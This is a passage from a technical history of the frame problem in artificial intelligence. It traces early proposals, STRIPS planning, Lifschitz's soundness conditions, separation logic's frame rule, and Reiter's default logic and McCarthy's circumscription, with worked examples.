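The third proposal came from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's 1964 book *Hypothetical Reasoning*, which deals with what to conclude from a supposition that contradicts one's beliefs. McCarthy and Hayes suggested assuming, after each action, that everything true before it is still true. Adding the action's effects would often produce a contradiction. A method like Rescher's would then remove sentences until the rest were consistent, and the removed sentences would show what the action had changed.

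When someone moves A to the garden, for example, the program carries forward the statements that A is blue and that A is in the house, then adds that A is in the garden. Since nothing can be in both places, the program must drop one of the two statements about position. It keeps the new one because the action has just made it true. It also keeps the statement that A is blue.

The correct update is less clear in an example that Bertram Raphael, who worked on SRI's robot, gave in *Research and Applications* (Raphael 1970). Box B1 is at position B with box B2 on top of it, and the robot pushes B1 to position C. The program carries forward the sentences that B2 is on B1 and that B2 is at B. If it also has a rule that a box on top of another is in the same place, it now has a contradiction. It can drop the sentence that B2 is at B and conclude that B2 moved to C with B1, or drop the sentence that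 B2 is on B1 and conclude that B2 fell off and stayed at B. Each option gives up only one old sentence, so any method for restoring consistency would need some further reason to prefer the first. McCarthy and Hayes had not investigated Rescher's method in enough detail to supply one.

### When a call fails, and what else it changes

The operators in the second proposal were mainly meant for another difficulty. According to the premises about the telephone, p will learn the number by looking it up and reach q by dialing it, but McCarthy and Hayes easily thought of reasons this might not happen. The page with q's number may be missing, p may be blind, someone may have inked the number out, the telephone company may have printed it wrongly, or q may have got the telephone only recently. The telephone system may be out of order, or q may suddenly be incapacitated. We can add a condition to the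 premises for each of these, but we can always think of more.

McCarthy later called this the *qualification problem*, the impossibility of listing everything that could stop an action from working. It concerns the conditions under which an action has its intended effect, whereas the frame problem concerns what the action leaves unchanged. Either can arise without the other. If p already knows the number, the plan has only one step, and the premises about s0 are enough to prove that it works without a frame axiom, but the telephone system may still be out of order. In an imaginary world of blocks where every move succeeds, no qualifications are needed, but we still need frame axioms to prove anything about the second move.

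The two problems overlap in practice because frame axioms need qualifications too. Under the repaired telephone axiom, q is in the same place after the lookup as before, but q might go out while p is turning the pages. In his 1980 notes, McCarthy considered whether the frame problem was best treated as a special case of the qualification problem. He wrote that the frame problem "may be the left ear of the elephant", and that the qualification problem might be the elephant. He recorded that Hayes thought the frame problem was separate and easier. The examples with one-step plans and obedient blocks support Hayes's view that the problems are separate, but they do not rule out McCarthy's hope that a single method might deal with both.

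Raphael's stacked boxes raise a further problem. Pushing B1 also moves B2, although the description of the action mentions only B1. Since the 1980s, researchers have used the name *ramification problem* for the difficulty of deriving such indirect effects without listing each one. The telephone call has indirect effects too, since q's line is busy during the call and nobody else can get through. The ramification problem and the frame problem place opposing demands on a program, which must assume enough persistence to conclude that p still has the telephone, but not so much that it concludes B2 stays at B with nothing under it.

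### Length and computing cost

McCarthy and Hayes discussed how many formulas one would have to write. SRI's robot was using Green's program QA3 to plan its actions, and there the researchers also had to worry about how long the computer took. Raphael credited Green with making the group realize early on how important the frame problem was. When the robot went from A to C, QA3 no longer knew where the boxes were until it had applied a frame axiom to each of them:

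At(x, y, s) ∧ x ≠ Robot → At(x, y, go(u, v, s))

Raphael complained of the "prodigious" number of axioms and of the effort the theorem prover spent "dragging along" facts that had not changed. He wrote that both grow explosively as problems become more complex. QA3's planning method had become extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations, and he blamed the frame problem for most of that inefficiency.

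Reducing the number of axioms does not by itself reduce the computation needed to reason with them. The axiom for assignments is a single line, but a program must apply it ten times to find out whether A is still blue after ten other actions. To find the values of 1,000 fluents that none of those actions change, it must apply the axiom 10,000 times. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, therefore distinguishes the *representational* frame problem, how to state the non-effects briefly, from the *inferential* one, how to derive them efficiently. He grants that Reiter's successor state axioms solve the first, and offers his own formalism for the second.

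Planning makes the problem worse, because a planner has to consider many plans that it will never carry out. Raphael estimated that a simple robot might have 1,000 facts about its surroundings, six plausible actions at each point, and tasks that take four actions. It would then have to consider roughly 1,000 possible situations, and storing all the facts separately for each would take about a million entries. If each action changes three facts, storing only the changes would take about 3,000 entries, but the program would then need a way to track which original facts still hold.

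The computer scientist Drew McDermott called the strategy behind most such programs "letting sleeping dogs lie". The program updates the entries that an action changes without checking the rest. An unchanged fact stays in memory and requires no computation, whereas a theorem prover like QA3 has to derive it again for each new situation.

McCarthy disagreed with McDermott's claim that the frame problem necessarily takes a lot of computation in logic. In a note to himself in the file of *The Frame Problem Today*, he planned to answer it with the example of the Tower of Hanoi, where solving the puzzle does not change the colors of the discs. One can prove this for all solutions, however long, by showing that no single move changes a color and then using induction on the number of moves. The proof does not have to carry each disc's color through each move. The positions of the discs do change,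 however, so a program computing where a particular disc is after twenty moves still has to find out which of the moves affected it.

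## Planning programs that change only what an action lists

In 1970, researchers at SRI stopped trying to prove that facts unaffected by an action stay true. Their robot, Shakey, was a cart that rolled through a few rooms and pushed large boxes around. Its new planning program, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), still described the world in logical formulas and used a version of Green's theorem prover to check whether a goal was true or an action possible. But to work out what an action would change, it edited its list of formulas. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that the frame problem had frustrated them, that default logic did not yet exist, and that they turned to "ad hoc" methods because they needed a planner that worked.

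Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe each action by a precondition, a *delete list* of formulas that may stop being true, and an *add list* of formulas that become true. If ATR(m) means that the robot is at m, the description of pushing object k from m to n is:

- Precondition: ATR(m) ∧ AT(k, m)
- Delete list: ATR(m), AT(k, m)
- Add list: ATR(n), AT(k, n)

An action changes only what is on its two lists, and everything else in the database stays as it was. Fikes and Nilsson later called this the *STRIPS assumption*.

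STRIPS finds plans by working backward from the goal. If the goal is ATR(b) and the robot is at a, the theorem prover fails to prove the goal. STRIPS then looks for an action whose add list would let the proof continue, finds "go from m to b", and makes its precondition, ATR(m), the next goal. The database contains ATR(a), so the plan is to go from a to b. Green's QA3 had used a single search to find both the plan and the proofs about each state. In an earlier technical note, *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) blamed this combined search for "gross inefficiency" and considered the need for frame axioms an even more serious drawback.

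### A move in the blocks world

McCarthy (1985), in *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, works through an example with four blocks. At the start, the database is:

- on(a, b)
- on(b, c)
- on(c, Table)
- on(d, Table)

The action move(x, y) puts block x on y. Its precondition is that x and y are different, x is not the table, nothing is on x and, unless y is the table, nothing is on y. The delete list contains on(x, z) for every z other than y, and the add list contains on(x, y).

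To apply move(a, Table), the program checks that the database has no entry putting anything on a. It then deletes on(a, b) and adds on(a, Table). Block b is still on c because the program did not delete on(b, c). If the database also contained color(a, blue), that entry would remain too, and the description of the move would not need to mention color. In the earlier example with 100 actions, 1,000 fluents and five changes per action, the lists replace 99,500 frame axioms with at most 1,000 entries, a deletion and an addition for each of the 500 changes.

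McCarthy showed that one axiom covers the whole procedure. If the precondition of action a is true in s, then for every proposition p:

db(p, result(a, s)) ↔ (db(p, s) ∧ ¬deleted(p, a, s)) ∨ add(p, a, s)

Here db(p, s) means that p is in the database for situation s. After an action, p is in the database if the action adds it, or if it was already there and the action does not delete it. If the precondition is false, the database does not change. From this axiom and the lists, one can prove that five moves build a tower with a on b, b on c and c on d: put a and then b on the table, c on d, b on c, and a on b. The axiom describes only what is in the database, and whether the database is true depends on the lists.

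### Missing effects and unsound updates

Raphael's example of stacked boxes shows how a list can go wrong. If B2 is on B1 and the robot pushes B1 from B to C, the description of pushing given above leaves AT(B2, B) in the database, although B2 has moved to C. A programmer could add a second action for pushing a box with another on top, but a stack of three would need a third action, because the form of an action's lists cannot vary with what is on the box.

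Fikes and Nilsson had a partial remedy for facts that the program derives from others. They chose some predicates, such as AT, as *primitive*, and required the lists to cover only those. Suppose the program concludes from the positions of B1 and B2 that they are next to each other. It stores NEXTTO(B1, B2) along with a record of the two AT formulas it depends on. When the robot pushes B1 away, the action deletes one of those formulas, and the program stops using the conclusion. This doesn't help with B2's position in the stack, since AT is primitive and the author has to list the change.

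True statements can also make a STRIPS database inconsistent. The 1970 version removes every formula that contains anything on the delete list. This sometimes removes too much, but Nilsson and Fikes wanted to guarantee that a consistent database would stay consistent. Suppose, though, that someone adds ¬on(a, Table) to the blocks database while a is on b. The statement is true and contains nothing on the delete list of move(a, Table), so it survives the move. The database then contains both on(a, Table) and ¬on(a, Table), and any goal follows from that contradiction. McCarthy credits the logician Vladimir Lifschitz with observing that STRIPS can be "unstable" in this way, and he regarded it as a defect of any system that updates facts by means other than deduction.

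In *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987), Lifschitz worked out what would make the procedure sound. His solution separates *atomic* formulas, which consist of one predicate and its arguments, from all others. An action's description is sound if, in every state where the precondition is true:

- the action can be carried out;
- every atomic formula that was true, and is not on the delete list, is still true afterward;
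- everything on the add list is true afterward.

Non-atomic formulas may appear in the initial database or on an add list only if they are true in every state. This condition allows a rule that no block is in two places but excludes ¬on(a, Table). Lifschitz proved that if the initial database is true and all the descriptions are sound, the database is still true after any plan that STRIPS accepts. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a computer-checked version of the proof.

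Lifschitz's second condition makes whoever writes the lists responsible for ensuring that the STRIPS assumption holds. The description of pushing violates this condition whenever the box being pushed has another on top, and the theorem then doesn't apply. In 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and credited Lifschitz with making it precise.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

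STRIPS is one example of the strategy that McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. A program that follows it can describe the current state of the world in any data structure, not just in logical formulas. The time an update takes depends on the number of changes, so updating a database of a million facts can be as fast as updating one with ten. Planning can still be hard, since the program has to choose among a great many sequences of actions. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even in a simple version of STRIPS, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

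The strategy is a bet that the lists are complete enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the database still has the spoon in the cupboard. (Philosophers object that the robot has no way to establish that it has updated everything it should.)

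Shakey's actions often had results that the planner had not predicted, so the robot could not rely entirely on the assumption that an action changes only what it lists. Fikes and Nilsson therefore gave it a program that monitored the plan during execution. For each point in the plan, the program worked out a *kernel*, the set of facts that must be true there for the remaining steps to succeed. Suppose the plan is to go from a to b and then push a box from b to c. After the first step, the kernel consists of the facts that the robot and the box are both at b. It does not include the color of the box or the positions of other boxes.

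After each step, the monitor checks whether the goal is already true, then whether the kernel for the last step is true, and so on back to the start. If someone else has pushed the box to c, the robot stops. If its wheels slipped and it is still at a, it repeats the first step. If no kernel is true, it makes a new plan. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from a false assumption about persistence, since the robot checks only the facts its plan depends on. The method relies on accurate sensors, and it will miss a change that matters to people but not to the plan.

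### Attempts to find a general principle

Other researchers in the early 1970s wanted a rule that would explain which facts stay true after an action. Raphael's *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (1971) is largely a survey that compares the remedies then under discussion. It treats the frame problem as the problem of keeping a program's model of the world up to date.

In *A Logic of Actions* (1971), Hayes proposed reasoning about which things are causally connected, so that an action on one object could affect only the objects connected to it. If the phone book has no connection with q, looking up a number in it leaves q at home. But if B2 is on B1, the two are connected, so the rule does not let us conclude that B2 stays in place when the robot pushes B1. In *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Hayes returned to the idea, compared several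 partial solutions, and argued that any general solution would need a theory of causal relations.

The proposal avoids the mistake about B2, but it requires a great many facts about what is *not* connected to what, and these facts change. Once someone puts a third box on B2, pushing B1 will move that box as well. A program therefore needs facts about which connections an action does not change, so the frame problem arises again for the fluent that describes connections.

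The Swedish computer scientist Erik Sandewall proposed an "Unless" operator in *An Approach to the Frame Problem and Its Implementation* (1972). "Unless P" holds if the program cannot prove P from the information it has been given. His persistence rule is roughly that an object keeps a property after an action unless the program can prove that the property has ended. In the painting example, the program concludes that A is still blue after someone moves it to the garden, because it cannot prove that A has stopped being blue. If we later add that moving an object into a pot of paint ends its color, the program no longer concludes that A stays blue after that move, and the persistence rule doesn't have to be rewritten.

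This is very close to the inertia default, and it handles exceptions that frame axioms cannot. But "unless" is hard to define precisely, because what the program can prove depends on which "unless" conditions hold, and that in turn depends on what it can prove. With the two rules "B, unless C" and "C, unless B", the program may conclude either B or C, depending on which rule it applies first. Reiter's default logic of 1980 gave such rules an exact meaning.

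### Planning languages today

Most planners now read problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee led by McDermott designed for a planning competition in 1998. PDDL's basic part keeps the two lists and the STRIPS assumption, as *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains.

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, define the update as removing the delete list from the old state and then adding the add list. The order matters because an atom on both lists ends up true. Their states contain only atoms, and an atom missing from the state counts as false. This removes the difficulty with ¬on(a, Table), because the negation is not stored and stops holding as soon as on(a, Table) enters the state. But the state cannot represent that a fact is unknown. If a box's location is missing, the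 planner treats the box as being nowhere.

Fuller versions of PDDL also allow conditional effects, such as "if anything is on the box, it moves too", and derived predicates, which the planner recomputes from rules after each action, much as STRIPS treated NEXTTO. An author can therefore describe pushing a loaded box in a single action, but still has to anticipate that something may be on the box.

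### Specifying what a program leaves alone

Programmers face the same difficulty when they specify what a procedure should do. Suppose the specification of deposit(account, n) requires only that the account's balance go up by n. A procedure that makes the deposit and also sets every other balance to zero meets this specification. Alex Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter explicitly treat this as the frame problem in their 1993 paper *…And Nothing Else Changes*.

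A common remedy is a *modifies clause*, which lists what the procedure may change. If the specification includes "modifies account.balance", the destructive procedure violates it. The clause resembles the lists in STRIPS, but STRIPS assumes that an action changes nothing outside its lists, whereas a verification tool such as Dafny checks the procedure's code and rejects the procedure if it might change anything outside the clause. A planner can't make the same check because it has no comparable code for the physical world.

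Modifies clauses become awkward when a program uses pointers, variables that hold the addresses of memory cells. Two pointers may hold the same address, so a change through one also changes what the other points to. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, deals with this. It uses the notation {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before program C runs, C runs without a memory error and Q is true if C finishes. The formula x ↦ 1 describes a piece of memory with exactly one cell, at address x, that contains 1. The formula P * R means that the memory divides into two separate parts, with P true of one and R true of the other.

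The logic's *frame rule*, named after the frame problem, is:

If {P} C {Q} holds, then {P * R} C {Q * R} holds, provided that C does not modify any variable in R.

Take a memory with two cells, where x is address 10, y is address 11, and both cells contain 1. The command [x] := 5 puts 5 in the cell at address x. We can prove a fact about this command that mentions only one cell:

{x ↦ 1} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5}

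Choosing y ↦ 1 as R, the frame rule gives:

{x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 1} [x] := 5 {x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 1}

So the second cell still contains 1, and nobody had to write that the command leaves it alone. The inference works because the star requires x and y to be different addresses. With an ordinary "and", x and y could be the same address, and the command would then change the cell at y too.

The rule is sound because {P} C {Q} means that C runs safely when it has only the memory that P describes. Using any other existing cell would cause an error and make the statement false. So the precondition limits what C can touch, and R can describe any amount of further memory. Hayes had wanted to infer persistence from a lack of causal connection, and here the star supplies that information. This works partly because writing to one memory cell never changes another, whereas moving a box can also move the boxes stacked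 on it.

The proviso concerns variables, not the cells they point to. The command y := x changes no cell, but it makes y hold address 10. Afterward, x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 1 is false, because x and y now hold the same address and one cell cannot be in both parts.

Under the frame rule, a proof about a procedure only has to cover the memory that the procedure uses, so a tool can analyze each procedure separately and reuse the result wherever a program calls that procedure. Facebook's Infer used separation logic this way to look for memory errors in the company's mobile apps.

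## Default rules and circumscription

In STRIPS, the inertia default is part of the procedure that updates the database. No premise expresses it, so the program cannot reason about it. McCarthy's Advice Taker needed the default as a premise alongside everything else people told it. If holds(p, s) means that fluent p is true in situation s, the simplest attempt at such a premise is:

holds(p, s) → holds(p, result(a, s))

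If this is true for every p, a and s, then no action can make a true p false, and someone who moves A from the house to the garden leaves it in both places. We therefore have to add conditions to the left-hand side, such as that a does not move the object p is about or drop it into a pot of paint. The list is endless because we can always think of another way for an action to disturb something.

Even a complete list of exceptions would not help much. *On Reasoning by Default* (Reiter, 1978) shows why with an example about birds. Suppose we write that a bird flies if it is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception. A program that knows only that Tweety is a bird cannot prove that Tweety is not a penguin, so it cannot conclude that Tweety flies. Similarly, it could conclude that A is still blue only after proving that there was no pot of paint in the garden.

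People draw such conclusions because they have not heard of any exception. A classical axiom cannot reproduce this reasoning because classical logic is monotonic. The conclusion that A is still blue would remain even if we learned that A had been painted.

The inertia default therefore needs a logic in which a conclusion can depend on the absence of a proof. In 1975 Ivan Kramosil argued that rules with a "cannot prove" condition either are meaningless or add no new theorems. Reiter replied that Kramosil had defined "theorem" incorrectly, but admitted that the right definition was still an open problem. A 1980 special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* contained three solutions, by Reiter, by McCarthy, and by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle.

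### Defaults and extensions

A *default* in Reiter's logic consists of a premise F, a justification G and a conclusion H:

F : M G / H

The M stands for "it is consistent to assume". A program may conclude H if it has established F and can assume G without contradiction. The rule about birds becomes bird(x) : M flies(x) / flies(x), and we can add the facts about penguins and ostriches separately, as we think of them. A default can have several justifications. It is *normal* if its only justification is the same as its conclusion.

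G has to be consistent with everything the program eventually concludes, including its conclusions from other defaults. Sandewall's "Unless" rules were circular in the same way, so their results could depend on which rule the program applied first. In 1978 Reiter called theories that behave like this "clearly unacceptable". Sandewall reports in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2006) that Reiter had relaxed that position by 1980.

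Reiter's solution was to guess the entire set of conclusions and then check the guess. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, explains the check roughly as follows:

1. Choose a set of sentences E as a candidate.
2. Discard every default that has a justification inconsistent with E.
3. Treat the remaining defaults as ordinary rules for getting from F to H, and derive everything that follows from the axioms by these rules and classical logic. Call the result E′.
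4. If E′ is the same set as E, then E is an *extension*.

*Reiter's logic for default reasoning* formally defines an extension using a function Γ. For any set S, Γ(S) is the smallest set that contains the axioms, everything that follows logically from its own members, and the conclusion of each default whose premise is in Γ(S) and whose justifications S does not rule out. An extension is a *fixed point* of Γ, meaning a set E for which Γ(E) = E.

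Two defaults can conflict. In an example of Reiter's, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican:

- quaker(x) : M pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)
- republican(x) : M ¬pacifist(x) / ¬pacifist(x)

Let E consist of the two facts about Nixon, pacifist(Nixon), and everything that follows from them. We discard the Republican default because its justification contradicts E. The Quaker default remains and gives pacifist(Nixon) again, so E′ = E and E is an extension. By the same reasoning, another extension contains ¬pacifist(Nixon).

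No other candidate works. If E contains neither sentence, both defaults apply and E′ is inconsistent. If E contains both, E is inconsistent, so neither default applies and E′ contains only what follows from the two facts.

Lifschitz counts a sentence as a consequence of a default theory if it is in every extension. By that standard, it follows neither that Nixon was a pacifist nor that he wasn't. A less cautious approach is to pick one extension and accept everything in it.

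Some theories have no extension. A default with no premise, the justification ¬p and the conclusion p can cause this. If E lacks p, the default applies and puts p into E′. If E contains p, the default does not apply, and E′ lacks p. Reiter proved that a theory always has an extension if all its defaults are normal, and he wrote in 1980 that he knew of no naturally occurring default that could not be put in normal form.

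McCarthy gave a counterexample in the same issue, the rule that crossing the tracks is unsafe if a train may be on them. The justification is that a train is on the tracks, and the conclusion is that crossing is unsafe. Someone hurrying to catch a train at a station on the other side should take the bridge, but should not conclude that the train is already there, since he would then give up. The obvious normal version, "crossing is unsafe if it is consistent to assume so", leaves out the train.

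### The frame default

For the frame problem, Reiter proposed a normal default. With *holds* and *result* in place of his own symbols, it is:

holds(p, s) : M holds(p, result(a, s)) / holds(p, result(a, s))

If fluent p is true before action a, and it is consistent to assume that p is still true afterward, the program concludes that it is.

Reiter published a version of the frame default in 1978, although Lifschitz dates it to Reiter's 1980 paper. Reiter credited the idea to Sandewall's "Unless" rule of 1972 and identified it with the STRIPS assumption. Under the 1978 rule, a program assumes that any predicate P is true after an action unless it can deduce that P is false. Reiter used the rule to show that a cube stays where it is while someone paints a box. But the rule lacks the premise that P was true before the action, so a program could use it to conclude that the cube was in any place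 the program could not rule out, regardless of where the cube had been. Sandewall's rule had included this premise, and Reiter restored it in 1980.

Lifschitz illustrates the frame default with a room. Alice is in it, Bob and Carol are not, and then Bob enters. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, the axioms are:

- In₀(Alice)
- ¬In₀(Bob)
- ¬In₀(Carol)
- Enter(Bob)
- Enter(x) → In₁(x)

These entail that Bob is in the room afterward, but nothing about where Alice and Carol are. We add one default for people who are in the room and one for people who are not:

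- In₀(x) : M In₁(x) / In₁(x)
- ¬In₀(x) : M ¬In₁(x) / ¬In₁(x)

Let the candidate E be everything that follows from the axioms together with In₁(Alice) and ¬In₁(Carol). The premise In₀(Alice) is an axiom and the justification In₁(Alice) is consistent with E, so the default gives In₁(Alice). The other default gives ¬In₁(Carol) in the same way. Bob was also outside, but the justification ¬In₁(Bob) contradicts the effect axiom, so the default does not apply to him. E′ therefore equals E, so E is an extension. It is the only one, because the axioms and defaults provide no way to derive that Alice has left or that Carol has come in.

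The extension also contains ¬Enter(Carol). Entering would have put Carol in the room, so the assumption that she is still outside implies that she did not enter.

If we now learn that Alice left as Bob came in, we can add Leave(Alice) and Leave(x) → ¬In₁(x) without changing either default. The justification In₁(Alice) is then no longer consistent with the axioms, and the program concludes that Alice is out.

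### Missionaries, cannibals and the missing bridge

McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, came from thinking about a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they outnumber them on either bank. Saul Amarel had represented each state of the puzzle by three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The solution is then a sequence of 12 states that begins with 331 and ends with 000.

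McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), asked what justifies translating the English text into those numbers. He imagined giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If we exclude bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When we tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

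The puzzle could never exclude everything a solver might think of. People usually take it for granted that the puzzle mentions everything relevant, and McCarthy wanted to formalize this assumption. A program that circumscribes bridges assumes that the only bridges are those whose existence follows from the puzzle's text. If someone adds that there is a bridge a mile upstream, the program no longer concludes that there is none.

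The boat needs more care, because assuming that only the things mentioned in the text exist rules out oars. McCarthy wrote that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, then assumed that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts. This treats things wrong with a boat as objects that logic can quantify over. McCarthy expected some philosophers to object, and challenged them to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without such objects.

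He also rejected the suggestion that the program should treat a bridge as improbable. People think of the normal interpretation first and usually don't consider a bridge, let alone assign it a probability. Still, he thought the assumption that there is no bridge was safe only in puzzles. Someone who met these six people at a real river should treat it as a conjecture and look around for a bridge.

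### Minimizing a predicate

Let T(P) be the axioms, written as a single sentence containing the predicate P, and let T(Φ) be the same sentence with Φ in place of P. The circumscription of P is:

T(P) ∧ ∀Φ [(T(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))]

The formula means that P satisfies the axioms, and that any predicate Φ that also satisfies them and applies only to things P applies to must apply to all of those things. So narrowing P would make the axioms false. The formula is second-order because ∀Φ ranges over predicates. In 1980 McCarthy left out ∀Φ and treated the rest as a schema, which gives a first-order sentence for each formula substituted for Φ.

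In one of McCarthy's examples, the axioms are just isblock(a) ∧ isblock(b) ∧ isblock(c). We choose "x = a or x = b or x = c" as Φ(x). This satisfies the axioms, and everything it is true of is a block, so the circumscription formula implies that every block is a, b or c. If we add isblock(d), Φ no longer satisfies the axioms unless d is another name for a, b or c, so the conclusion no longer follows.

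We can also describe circumscription in terms of models. Take two models that have the same objects and agree on everything except P. One is smaller than the other if the things P applies to in it are a proper subset of the things P applies to in the other. A *minimal model* is one with no smaller model. McCarthy proved that every sentence his pattern yields is true in all minimal models.

A set of axioms can have several minimal models or none. If the only axiom is isblock(a) ∨ isblock(b), then either a is the only block or b is, and circumscription does not determine which. There is no minimal model if a predicate has to apply to at least one whole number, and to n + 1 whenever it applies to n, because we can always remove the smallest number it applies to and still satisfy both conditions.

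### Abnormality

In 1980 McCarthy mainly applied circumscription to the qualification problem. He remarked only briefly that it might also express that everything stays where it was unless one can prove that it moved. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, a draft of a paper he published the next year, develops this with a predicate *ab*, for "abnormal". In a general form, the axiom is:

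holds(p, s) ∧ ¬ab(p, e, s) → holds(p, result(e, s))

A fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event persists through it. We then circumscribe *ab*, so that as few facts as possible are abnormal. In the earlier example with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, this axiom and at most 500 statements about what is abnormal replace the 99,500 frame axioms.

McCarthy's own version has a separate axiom for each property of a block. The one for location is:

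¬ab(aspect1(x, e, s)) → location(x, result(e, s)) = location(x, s)

The axiom for color is the same but uses *aspect2*. He needed separate aspects because moving a block makes it abnormal in its location, but it should stay normal in its color.

He also wrote that a moved block is always abnormal in *aspect1*, and that it reaches its destination unless it is abnormal in *aspect3*, for example because it is too heavy. Without the first axiom, the block would move and be abnormal in *aspect1* in some minimal models, but stay put and be abnormal in *aspect3* in others, so the program could not conclude that the move had succeeded.

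We can work through the room by hand. We keep the five axioms about Alice, Bob and Carol, add that Bob and Carol are different people, and replace the two defaults with:

- In₀(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → In₁(x)
- ¬In₀(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → ¬In₁(x)

Bob must be abnormal, since he was outside before and inside afterward. To show that nobody else is, we look for predicates that satisfy all the axioms and make only Bob abnormal:

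- ab′(x): x is Bob
- Enter′(x): x is Bob
- In₁′(x): x was in the room before, or x is Bob

Bob enters and ends up inside, and everyone else stays where they were, so all the axioms hold. Since Bob is abnormal in any case, *ab′* applies only to things that *ab* applies to. Circumscription then implies that *ab* applies only to Bob. Alice and Carol are therefore normal, so Alice is still in the room and Carol is still outside.

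We changed three predicates in this proof but minimized only one. When we circumscribe, we have to specify which other predicates may vary. If In₁ could not vary, a model in which Alice has vanished would be minimal too, because we could not make her normal without putting her back in the room. If Enter could not vary, a model in which Carol came in with Bob would be minimal, and we could conclude nothing about her.

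Letting too many predicates vary is also a mistake. In a set of axioms about birds, McCarthy found that if the program could vary what counts as a bird, a penguin, an ostrich or a canary, it would eliminate all abnormality by inferring that there are no birds. He had no satisfactory way to specify which predicates a program should vary, but provisionally suggested storing such instructions in a separate "policy" database.

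McCarthy found another difficulty. Suppose things normally don't fly, canaries normally do, and Tweety is a canary. Tweety must be abnormal either as a thing, if he flies, or as a canary, if he doesn't, and minimizing *ab* doesn't determine which. The common-sense conclusion is that Tweety flies, so McCarthy proposed *prioritized circumscription*, which minimizes some kinds of abnormality before others. He did not yet have a general rule for setting the priorities.

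### McDermott and Doyle's logic

McDermott and Doyle also used an M for "it is consistent to assume", but made it part of the language. The default about birds is then an ordinary sentence, bird(x) ∧ M flies(x) → flies(x), and M can also appear inside longer sentences. As Mott explains in *Default non-monotonic logic*, they added a single rule, which lets the program conclude Mp if p is consistent with what it has already concluded. This rule is circular in the same way as Reiter's defaults, and McDermott and Doyle also defined the possible sets of conclusions as fixed points.

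Their logic grew out of Doyle's truth maintenance system, a program that recorded the reasons for each of its beliefs. A reason could be that some other belief was missing. If that belief was added later, the program withdrew whatever had depended on its absence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it could be hard to work out what such a system ought to conclude even in fairly simple cases, and the logic was meant to settle this.

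The 1980 version hardly captured the meaning of "consistent", because a theory could contain both Mp and ¬p without contradiction. In 1982 McDermott tried to fix this by adding the axioms of standard modal logics, which deal with necessity and possibility. With the strongest of these, S5, the logic became monotonic again.

### Three definitions of a conclusion

Cautious conclusions are those that appear in every extension in default logic, or in every fixed point in McDermott and Doyle's logic. Under circumscription, they are whatever the second-order formula entails, which is what is true in all the minimal models. All three approaches avoid contradiction in the Nixon example, but none determines whether he was a pacifist. With circumscription, it follows only that he is abnormal either as a Quaker or as a Republican.

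In another of Reiter's examples, people normally live in the same city as their wife and in the same city as their employer, but one man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. Circumscription implies that he lives in one of the two cities. McCarthy was not entirely satisfied even with this cautious conclusion, because someone whose wife and employer are in different cities is more likely than most people to live in neither.

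Default logic and circumscription differ on general statements. Suppose that by default, a block is not on another block. For each named block, default logic implies that it is not on block a. But it does not follow that *no* block is on a, since there might be a block without a name. McCarthy pointed out that circumscription does give the general conclusion, which a program needs to infer that a is clear.

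None of the three methods comes with a procedure guaranteed to find all the conclusions. In first-order logic, a systematic search eventually finds any proof that exists, but it may run forever if there is none. Before applying a default, a program must establish that there is no proof of the contrary. Reiter recognized in 1978 that there may be no algorithm for this, and that it may be impossible even to list the conclusions one by one. Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) gave a complete proof theory for a very large class of defaults and connected it to a resolution theorem prover, but the theory still required consistency checks, as does McDermott and Doyle's rule for M.

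Circumscription does not need such checks, because everything happens inside the logic. McCarthy considered this an advantage as long as no program could do the checks. Instead, someone has to find the right predicates to substitute, as we did for the room. Circumscription also uses second-order logic, which has no complete proof procedure. Lifschitz had shown that for some axioms without functions, the circumscription formula is equivalent to a first-order one, but the situation calculus depends on the function *result*, which generates new situations without end.

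By 1985 nobody had tested any of the three methods much on the frame problem. According to Lifschitz, as late as 1987 no one had used the frame default to describe a specific domain. McCarthy had used EKL, an interactive proof checker, to check two circumscription proofs, one about which birds fly and the other about whether different names refer to different things. EKL could not circumscribe, so he entered the circumscription formula as an assumption. Checking the proofs exposed errors in his axioms. He also reported that no reasoning program used circumscription yet.

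Neither proof involved an action. McCarthy wrote that his axioms about moving and painting blocks solved the frame problem for that domain, but he gave no proof. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that minimizing abnormality gives the wrong answer in a story with three actions, though the frame default later proved successful.

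## The Yale shooting problem and the replies to it

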